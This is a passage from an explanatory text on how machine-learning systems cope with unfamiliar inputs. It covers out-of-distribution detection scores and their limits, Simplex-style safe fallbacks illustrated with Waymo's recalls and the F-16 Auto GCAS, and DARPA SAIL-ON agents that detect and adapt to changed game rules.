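The matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, the formula gives the square of the number of standard deviations between the input and the average. If known insects average 10 mm in length with a standard deviation of 1 mm, a 14 mm insect scores 16. If the standard deviation is 4 mm, the same insect scores 1.

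Other one-class models measure the distance from an input to the nearest training example, or test whether a network can reproduce the input. NavLab, a self-driving van of the early 1990s, used the second method. According to Dietterich, its network predicted a steering angle from the camera image and also tried to reproduce the image. A poor reproduction suggested that the steering angle should not be trusted.

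*Open-set recognition* combines a boundary of this kind with ordinary classification. Walter Scheirer, Terrance Boult and colleagues formalised it in 2013 using *open space*, the part of feature space far from all training examples. The *open-space risk* of a class is

R_O = (size of the open space labelled as the class) / (size of all the space labelled as the class)

Suppose the training bicycles all have values between 20 and 30 on some feature, and everything outside that range counts as open space. A classifier that labels everything from 0 to 100 as "bicycle" has an open-space risk of 90%. If it accepts only values from 15 to 35, the risk is 50%. It could reduce the risk to zero by accepting only 20 to 30, but would then reject a real bicycle at 31. The classifier therefore has to minimise a weighted sum, which *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) writes as

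R_O + λ · (error on the training data)

The designer chooses λ. The same formalisation measures how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes) )

Dietterich's insect classifier was trained to recognise 54 classes. If it met 1,200 kinds of insect in the field, the openness would be 0.71, where 0 is a closed world. Researchers can calculate openness for a benchmark, but not for a delivery robot, because nobody knows how many kinds of object it will meet.

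*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that setting a threshold on the softmax probability helps somewhat but does not solve the problem. Its own method, *OpenMax*, adds an "unknown" class after training:

1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network labels correctly.
2. Fit a curve to the largest distances between those images and the average.
3. For a new image, use the curve to judge how extreme its distance from the class is. Reduce the class's logit accordingly and give the amount removed to "unknown".
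4. Apply softmax to all the classes, including "unknown".

If the leading class has a logit of 5 and the image is far enough from that class's typical examples to reduce the logit by 60%, the class keeps 2 and "unknown" receives 3. "Unknown" then wins unless another class has a higher logit.

### Scores from an ordinary classifier

Most recent detectors leave the classifier unchanged and calculate a score from its logits or features. The simplest score, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016, is the *maximum softmax probability*, the p in Chow's rule. Another is the largest logit. The *energy score* uses all the logits:

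E = −log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

A low energy means the input looks familiar. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025), the score comes from a theoretical relationship between an input's energy and its likelihood under the training distribution. In the example, the logit and energy scores separate the two objects, while the softmax probability does not:

| | Largest probability | Largest logit | Energy |
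|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian (6, 2, 1) | 98% | 6 | −6.02 |
| Inflatable figure (3, −1, −2) | 98% | 3 | −3.02 |

The *Mahalanobis score* uses the features. It calculates the distance d(z) from the average of each known class and keeps the smallest.

### Fifty false alarms for each real one

The usual measure of a detector is the *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, give an equivalent definition. Pick one familiar and one unfamiliar input at random, and let s be the detector's familiarity score:

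AUROC = P(s_familiar > s_unfamiliar) + ½ · P(s_familiar = s_unfamiliar)

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Engineers also need a figure for how well detection works at a particular threshold. The *false-alarm rate at 95% detection* is the share of familiar inputs that trigger an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Many papers report the reverse under the name FPR@95, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

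Consider a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99. Now let it check 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar:

| | Inputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand for half the alarms to be real.

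This problem does not show up in benchmarks. Tests of open-set recognition typically contain equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, according to *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023). In such a test, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. The AUROC does not show the problem either, because it does not change with the proportion of unfamiliar inputs. A robot can look at an object several times before it reacts, but this helps less if the same glare or odd angle causes a false alarm each time.

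### When foreign images look more likely

A *generative model* learns which images are probable, but flagging those to which it gives a low probability can miss unfamiliar inputs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this method with a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The paper measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. Photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.389, compared with 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 3.386 for the training photographs. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits per image than the new CIFAR-10 photographs.

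The result held for three types of generative model and several pairs of datasets, but not when the datasets were swapped. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to photographs of animals and vehicles. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the data's averages and variances. House-number images vary less than the photographs and lie near the middle of the range the photographs cover.

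A biased coin shows how an unfamiliar input can have a high likelihood. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. Anyone who saw that sequence would still suspect a different coin, because ordinary sequences contain about 600 heads. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject this explanation of the image results and attribute them to errors in the models' estimates.

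However, better estimates would not be enough by themselves. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, rates larger numbers as more unusual and reaches 0.92. It does better only because the unfamiliar inputs lie to the right of the familiar ones. If they were centred on −2, it would do far worse than guessing.

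### Absent features

Detectors that measure distance often fail when applied to the features of a trained classifier. Dietterich reports a test on small photographs with 80 known classes and 20 new ones. Two standard outlier detectors had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing. Using the largest softmax probability as the score gave 0.67, and using the largest logit gave 0.72.

Training pulls the known classes away from the centre of the feature space, each in its own direction. Most images of new classes stay near the centre and others land among the known classes, so they are not outliers.

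Dietterich and Guyer explain this with the *familiarity hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, an elephant that is new to a network activates fewer of the features that the network learned for other animals, so all the network's logits are low. The network has no features for the trunk and tusks, so it does not use them to detect that the elephant is new. To test this, they blurred the objects in photographs to see which features responded to the object rather than the background. Features that signal the presence of a familiar pattern accounted for nearly all the variation in the largest logit.

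If the hypothesis is right, a detector of this kind will make two kinds of mistake. An elephant with wings still activates all the elephant features, so the detector misses the wings. A familiar object that is partly hidden activates fewer features and causes a false alarm. For example, the detector might flag a pedestrian behind a large parcel but not one with a ladder strapped to their back.

New classes that closely resemble known ones are also hard to detect, because they share most of the same features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

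*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 models with 21 detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images and found that better classifiers are not, in general, better detectors. For some years it had seemed that they were, and Dietterich cites experiments in which a carefully trained ordinary classifier did about as well as specialised methods. In the 2026 tests, many of the detectors worked well with classifiers trained in the standard way and got worse with others. Standard training may therefore be a reasonable default. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared four training objectives and found that the standard one gave the most consistent detection.

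### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when any algorithm could succeed. They call detection learnable if an algorithm that trains only on familiar inputs gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error, given enough examples. It has to do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration. They prove that this requires

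lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × (lowest error on familiar inputs) + α × (lowest error on unfamiliar inputs)

for every α, the proportion of unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose a known insect and a new one look identical in some photographs. A program that accepts everything makes no errors on the known insect, and one that rejects everything makes none on the new insect, so the right-hand side is zero. But no program can classify both insects correctly when their photographs are identical, so the left-hand side is above zero and detection is not learnable. Whether it is better to accept or reject those photographs depends on how common the new insect is, which cannot be learned from photographs of the known one.

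Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for certain limited families of classifiers. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, then proved that detection can still be impossible without those limits, which disproved one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures. Any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

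Garov and Chaudhuri also found conditions that make detection possible. If every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept everything within τ of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, designers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

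The designers have to know τ, though, so they must know something about inputs that nobody has seen. The uncertainty set in robust control requires a similar assumption. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter, no method can guarantee better results than guessing. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their theory does support detection when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.

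### Are the detectors answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors have a more basic fault, which is that they measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier's features can show whether the input looks unusual to the network, and its logits can show whether the choice of label is uncertain.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because the network had never needed to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. A model can also be uncertain about familiar images, for instance when they contain several objects from different classes. Scores based on the logits separated such images from new classes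 with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 image classifiers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, these scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

To find out how much of the error any detector could remove, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. On a difficult benchmark, even the oracle fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC with the largest model, which had been trained on images from across the internet. Real detectors did worse, because nobody can tell in advance which features will matter. The features that best revealed one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

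An obvious remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The trained network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) supports part of this argument but shows that some reported failures come from faulty tests. Balachandran investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although the model had trained on memos and the detector's familiar examples included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. But in 19 settings without this mistake, a program given labelled examples of the unfamiliar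 inputs identified them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. Balachandran presents these results as complementing Li and colleagues' critique, not rebutting it.

Results from 2026 vary widely between applications. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Over 264 settings, every detector without labelled unfamiliar examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even programs that had such examples averaged only about 0.54, so the models' features seem to contain little of the necessary information. Detectors can do much better on images. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the energy score reached an AUROC of 0.815 on one benchmark with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and the paper's own method reached 0.986. But CLIP had probably encountered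 many of the supposedly unfamiliar objects in its training, so these results are weaker evidence about objects that are new to everyone.

The critique therefore holds against a general detector, but not against every particular use of detectors. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. An engineer who can confirm that such a gap exists has some reason to rely on a detector.

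Whether a detector should flag an unfamiliar input also depends on what the detector is for. Li and colleagues count a language model's confidence about most inputs from a dataset called SNLI as a failure. But the model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and SNLI contains the same task with different sentences, so many of the confident answers may have been right.

### After the alarm

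Researchers distinguish a *covariate shift*, in which the inputs look different but the right labels stay the same, from a *semantic shift*, in which new classes appear. Snow on the pavement is a covariate shift for the delivery robot, and a Onewheel is a semantic one. Li and colleagues point out that a good classifier should often keep classifying inputs after a covariate shift, and that training it to be uncertain can prevent this. In their test, one such method reduced accuracy on altered images by more than 10%. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that even shifts of the same type differ in their risks and the response they need.

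Dietterich lists several possible repairs. A model that meets a new kind of object needs new training images, while one that meets a new kind of obstruction may need another sensor. For a new hazard, someone has to work out when it occurs and retrain the controller to avoid it. *Deep Active Learning in the Open World* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates part of the first repair. Its method uses an energy score to choose images that probably show new classes, and after people label them, it adds the classes to the model. Labelling takes time, and if people had to check every alarm in the base-rate example, they would look at 5,090 images to find 95.

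The delivery robot on the pavement can't wait for new training data. A smeared lens, an unfamiliar scooter and a person in a carnival costume could all produce the same score. But the robot should stop and have the lens cleaned, keep its distance from the scooter, and treat the person like any other pedestrian. The score by itself can therefore only trigger a response that someone chose beforehand, such as switching to a backup.

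## Falling back to a safe state or to a person

A delivery robot that can't identify what its cameras show can still stop and call a remote operator. It gives up the delivery, at least for a while, to avoid hurting anyone. This aim is lower than that of the robots that learned to walk on broken legs, because the delivery robot completes no deliveries until someone helps. In return, the designers don't have to predict or diagnose the surprise. They need a simple behaviour they trust and a reliable rule for when to switch to it.

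### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. It combines a capable controller that nobody can prove safe, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. Neural networks usually serve as the capable controller. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that neural networks are hard to verify partly because their behaviour depends mainly on data rather than written instructions.

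*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort lists. One is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to verify. The system tries the fast program first. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever is wrong with the fast program.

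A moving machine is harder to protect because there may be no way to check whether a steering command is correct. But the switch can check what state the command would lead to. *Certified Control* (2021) describes how designers first define a safe region of states, which excludes outcomes such as collisions. Inside it they define a smaller *recovery region*, from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The capable controller may do anything while the machine stays in the recovery region, and the simple controller takes over at the boundary.

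Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex and gives the best performance, while its secondary controller relies on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

A second complex controller would be a worse backup than a simple one, since it might fail in the same situations as the first. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides by Foo on Sha's 2001 article, summarises the article's conclusion that splitting development effort between different versions can raise or lower reliability, and that a simple, reliable core matters most.

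### Thirty metres before the obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller can only brake, which slows the car by 5 m/s every second, and the brakes take half a second to respond. With v for the speed, t for the delay and a for the deceleration, the car needs a distance of

v·t + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 m

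The switch must therefore act at least 30 metres before the obstacle. At 29 metres the car has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a collision.

The calculation uses only speed and distance, so the result is the same whether the capable controller has mislabelled the obstacle, stopped working or met something absent from its training. Simplex can therefore handle a cause that nobody foresaw, much as the robust controller could handle chewing gum on a wheel.

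Falling back to a safe state depends on similar assumptions. If wet leaves halve a car's braking to 2.5 m/s², for example, the car needs 52.5 metres to stop. If the switch still acts at 30 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at 10.6 m/s.

The obstacle must also be detectable from far enough away. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a design that checks a car's neural network with a simpler program, which looks for obstacles in the measurements of a laser scanner. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

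y ≥ k·x + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, it is certain to detect a box half a metre high only within 20 metres. To stop in that distance, the car in the example must drive no faster than about 11.9 m/s. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles stand still or move away. It doesn't cover a child running into the road.

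### A pilot as the unproven controller

The capable controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce *runtime assurance*, a general term for systems that check a controller during operation and override it when necessary.

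Auto GCAS predicts the path of its standard recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path comes within a safety margin of the terrain, so it didn't have to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

Its designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. The order mattered because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot said that a single false activation would probably make them do so. To find out how late the system should act, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they counted an activation as nuisance-free only if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground.

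Designers also need a rule for returning control. An *unlatched* system returns it as soon as the danger condition ends. If the car's capable controller keeps accelerating towards the obstacle, the system brakes, releases and brakes again. A *latched* system keeps control until it meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground, and other systems wait for a person.

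### Making the fallback less cautious

A fallback can reduce performance even when nothing is wrong. Perception Simplex, the earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, can respond only with a full stop, and it treats an obstacle in the next lane like one straight ahead. Their version uses the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries to brake for obstacles in the car's lane, release the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignore the rest. If the main software supports it, the safety program also reports the obstacle to that software and gives it a chance to plan a safer path before overriding it.

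Letting a safety program use output from a neural network normally defeats the program's purpose. Bansal and colleagues prove that their guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. The risk rises if both fail together. If each fault had a 50% chance (an invented figure) of spreading to the next component, the car would fail 50% of the time with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with the new design, and 75% with no safety program.

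Other researchers try to enlarge the region in which the capable controller can act freely. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) work out the region during operation to suit the current context, and switch between several verified controllers. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup in advance, so even a neural network can serve as the backup.

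### The minimal risk condition

The engineering society SAE International calls the state an automated vehicle falls back to the *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car may stop in its lane, pull over, or drive back to its depot. In a car with *conditional* automation, a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over. A car with *high* automation, such as a robotaxi, must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

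Some machines can't stop safely. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stand still in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling as its safe state. For a spacecraft, they suggest a safe orbit. Even on the ground, the "minimal" risk that remains after stopping may be considerable, as it was when the Coco delivery robot stalled on a railway line in Miami.

### Hazards nobody has listed

A car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed, for example if its software doesn't recognise an unusual barrier. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with such cases under the name *safety of the intended functionality*. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous:

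| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm that the car handles them | Redesign the function or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable |
| Unknown | No action needed | Search for them, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Engineers look for unknown hazards in varied test drives, simulations and reports from cars already in service. Each hazardous scenario they find moves into the "known" row, where they can work on it. The standard does not require them to find every hazard, which would be impossible.

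Long test drives can put an upper bound on the estimated rate of remaining hazards. If these hazards occur independently and at a constant rate, driving three million kilometres without encountering one gives 95% confidence that they occur less than once per million kilometres. But this calculation holds only while conditions stay the same, and a city-wide power cut changes them for every car in the city at once.

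### When stopping is the hazard

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 was a large-scale test of self-driving cars falling back to a person or to a stop. Waymo says its cars request confirmation at dark traffic lights because of a precaution it introduced early in its deployment.

Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions, so other drivers had to swerve around them. Some also blocked other robotaxis. Commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, suggests that staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

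Any fallback to a person needs enough staff for the worst hour, because one event can affect the whole fleet. As an invented example, suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute and a power cut raises the number arriving from 10 a minute to 60. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

Stopping also does more harm as more cars stop. If continuing carries a one in 1,000 chance of a crash that does 1,000 units of harm, its expected harm is 1 unit. Stopping is better on a quiet street, where it might do 0.1 units of harm, but worse in a crowded junction, where it might do 5. A rule that every car should stop and ask when in doubt can therefore work for one car but do more harm than continuing would when hundreds of cars follow it.

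Waymo eventually paused its service, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it makes safety depend more on the cars' own decisions.

### When nothing triggers the fallback

Waymo's recall over gates and chains shows another limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in May 2025, covers 1,212 vehicles. It lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. Waymo attributed them to how its software detected or responded to the barriers. The company had identified the problem before NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and had updated every car by late December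 that year, so the recall covered a repair it had already made.

Gates and chains are familiar to any driver, but if the car's software doesn't treat a chain as an obstacle, it won't trigger a stop or a call for help. Unless a separate program detects the chain, the fallback is no better than the detector that triggers it. A more sensitive detector can produce many false alarms, as the base-rate example showed.

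Detecting a hazard isn't always enough either. According to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable floodwater on 20 April 2026, slowed down, and drove on. Slowing down is a sensible response to many surprises, but the safe response here was to stop. Waymo recalled its cars over the fault.

Failures at road works have proved harder to fix. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp closure signs. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have entered the construction zones because they failed to recognise them or because they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

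In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and that the department said such incidents had recurred despite corrective measures. Waymo said the incidents at the closure caused no collisions or injuries.

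Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for not staying stopped at police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). To obey the hand signals, the cars needed reliable rules for both when to stop and when to move again.

These incidents show that a fallback can be missing when a car needs it, though they don't show how often Waymo's cars fail compared with human drivers. Some failures may not leave a record. Dietterich gives the example of a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of its way, the car measures more than two metres and records no problem.

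People then have to notice the danger and provide the fallback themselves. California did this for a whole fleet when it banned robotaxi trips on freeways because the cars could not reliably recognise a closed road.

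## Agents that detect, diagnose and adapt to changed rules

A fallback can keep a machine safe while people work out what has changed. Researchers in *open-world learning* try to build agents that work this out themselves and then carry on with the task.

Much of this research comes from SAIL-ON, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in February 2019 and ran until 2023. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), programme manager Ted Senator said, "Imagine if the rules for chess were changed mid-game." For example, the board might become larger, or rooks might start moving like bishops. Senator wanted an AI system to recognise that the game had changed, work out how, adapt its play and update its model of the game.

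The military also lacked data. Self-driving cars had learned from tens of millions of miles on roads with known rules, and Senator thought it impractical to collect as much from hostile, off-road terrain.

In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2020), Pat Langley called for research on agents that respond to sudden, lasting changes in their surroundings. He argued that researchers had studied the necessary abilities separately rather than together. Langley treats novelty as a transformation of the environment. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) lists his examples as changes in space and time, structure, processes and constraints. For the delivery robot, these might be a relocated depot, a redesigned parcel locker, a battery that drains faster and a new ban on robots in one street.

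### What counts as new

In 2021, Terrance Boult and colleagues published a formal framework that defines novelty separately for the world, the agent's observations and the agent's internal state. In each case, something is novel if it differs from past experience by more than a set amount.

Something can be new in the world, in the agent's observations or in its internal state without being new in all three. When rain washes a bus shelter clean, the world has changed, but the robot's camera images may contain nothing unusual. When dirt smears the lens, the images are new although the street is the same. An image can also be new without producing a new internal state, as with the network that had learned about cats and represented dogs in almost the same way.

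*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) measures novelty by the distance from the nearest class the agent has learned, as the Mahalanobis score does. For example, a hotel robot that greets guests by name should ask a person's name when their face is too far from its pictures of every guest it knows.

A novelty may also have no effect on the agent's task, in which case researchers call it a *nuisance novelty*. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lamp's height, which may be new to a robot vacuum cleaner but makes no difference to its cleaning.

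### Eight types of change

A working group within SAIL-ON sorted changes into eight types. Holder and colleagues illustrate them with chess:

| Type | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act on purpose | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Others that act on purpose | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | How another agent behaves | The opponent takes longer over each move |
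| Relations | How things are arranged | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | Capturing a piece also removes one's own |
| Environment | Conditions that apply to everything | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | What others are trying to achieve | Winning requires capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Changes that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

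The categories can overlap, since a new opening could also count as a new way of behaving. The list still helps test designers, who might otherwise write only changes that involve new objects.

### A hidden and lasting change

According to Holder and colleagues, the people who tested an agent had often been the people who built it, so the changes in the tests were not truly unanticipated. DARPA therefore separated the two jobs. Ten teams designed agents and six others wrote the tests, with a "firewall" between them. A trial went as follows:

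1. The agent learned the ordinary version of the task beforehand.
2. It began the trial with ordinary tasks.
3. At a moment the agent could not know, the evaluators introduced a change, which lasted until the end of the trial.
4. The agent reported when it believed something had changed, and the evaluators measured its performance throughout.

For comparison, the evaluators ran the same trial with a strong agent that had no mechanism for handling novelty. They then repeated the trial many times, varying when the change occurred. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight types of change in three settings and a military one, so a team could not succeed by tailoring its agent to a single game.

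### A Monopoly player that corrects its rules

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a Monopoly agent that looks only one move ahead, because a single round of dice and opponents' decisions can ruin a longer plan. The agent values each possible position by adding up its property, the rent it expects to gain or lose, and its prospects of completing a colour set. Rents, prices and dice probabilities are variables in this calculation, so when the agent observes that one has changed, it updates the number and its play changes too.

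In trials of 100 games against three standard opponents, the agent won 76% of games before any changes. It won only 29% after the hardest new classes of objects or actions were introduced, while the best competing team's agent won 43%. But after the hardest changes to the board's layout and colour sets, the agent won 82%, even though it had correctly detected only 32% of those changes.

A later agent, by many of the same researchers, can work out a new rule by logic. Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, describe the steps:

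1. The agent uses its rules to predict the board after each move.
2. It compares the prediction with the actual board.
3. If they differ, it takes a number in the rules that might be wrong and lists the values it could have.
4. It eliminates every value that would not have produced the actual board.
5. If one value remains, the agent writes it into its rules and plans with it from then on.

Suppose a player with $500 pays to leave jail. The agent's rules set the fine at $50, so it predicts the player will have $450 left, but the player has $477. The agent considers every fine from $1 to $500, and only $23 fits. It corrects the rule from one observation, much as the delivery robot could calculate k from a single error.

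The agent chooses a move by simulating a few steps under the corrected rules and estimating the rest. Thai and colleagues keep the simulations short partly to limit the harm from an incorrectly inferred rule.

An outside team tested the agent on more than 60 changes, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The agent raised no false alarms and detected every change except a fifth of those in the hardest "relations" group. It won 79% to 98% of games before the change and 74% to 99% afterwards, depending on the type and difficulty of the change.

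Adaptation explains only part of this success. In Thai and colleagues' own tests, the agent won 82% to 90% of games after a change, but it still won 68% to 76% with its novelty handling switched off. The outside evaluation used a faster Python version because the logic program could take too long, so its results do not directly test the method in the jail example.

The agent missed some changes because it never made the moves that would have revealed them. For example, if a new rule required players to build houses evenly across the green properties, an agent that never owned the full green set would not encounter it.

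The logical method also works only when a new number is enough to describe the changed rule, because it doesn't search for new formulas. If the new fine were 5% of a player's cash, the agent would infer a fine of $25 from a player with $500, then $50 from a player with $1,000, and would keep replacing one wrong number with another.

### Learning the one step that fails

Sometimes an agent can't solve a problem by correcting its rules, because the rules lack a concept that the solution needs, as the robot's rules did at the painted door. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) combines a planner with reinforcement learning to deal with such cases.

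Their agent lives on a grid of 12 by 12 squares inspired by the game Minecraft, where it collects wood and rubber to make a pogo stick. In one test, rubber can suddenly be obtained only from a new kind of tree, and only after the agent places a tap in front of it. RAPid-Learn then does the following:

1. The planner makes a plan from the actions it knows, and the agent carries it out.
2. The step "extract rubber" does not have its expected effect, so the agent interrupts the plan.
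3. The agent checks whether it has already learned a routine for this failure. If not, it begins to practise.
4. It earns 1,000 points for reaching any state from which the planner can complete the task. It loses 350 if it achieves what the failed step was for but has made the task impossible, for instance by wasting materials. Every other step costs one point.
5. Once it succeeds reliably, it stores the routine, returns to the plan, and uses the routine whenever that step fails again.

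When it practises, the agent favours new actions and the action that failed, and the planner sometimes takes it straight to a new object. In the rubber test, the agent learned to stand one square away from the tree, place the tap and then extract the rubber. The planner could not have found this solution because it could not represent "one square away".

Goel and colleagues compared RAPid-Learn with neural networks that had learned the whole task before the change and continued to learn afterwards. The table gives the number of steps needed to adapt and the success rate after that, for one version of RAPid-Learn and the faster of two such networks:

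| Change | RAPid-Learn | Network that continued to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber requires a tap | 28,500 steps, 95% | Never learned it |
| Trees can be cut only with an axe | 2,350 steps, 95% | 98,000 steps, 90% |
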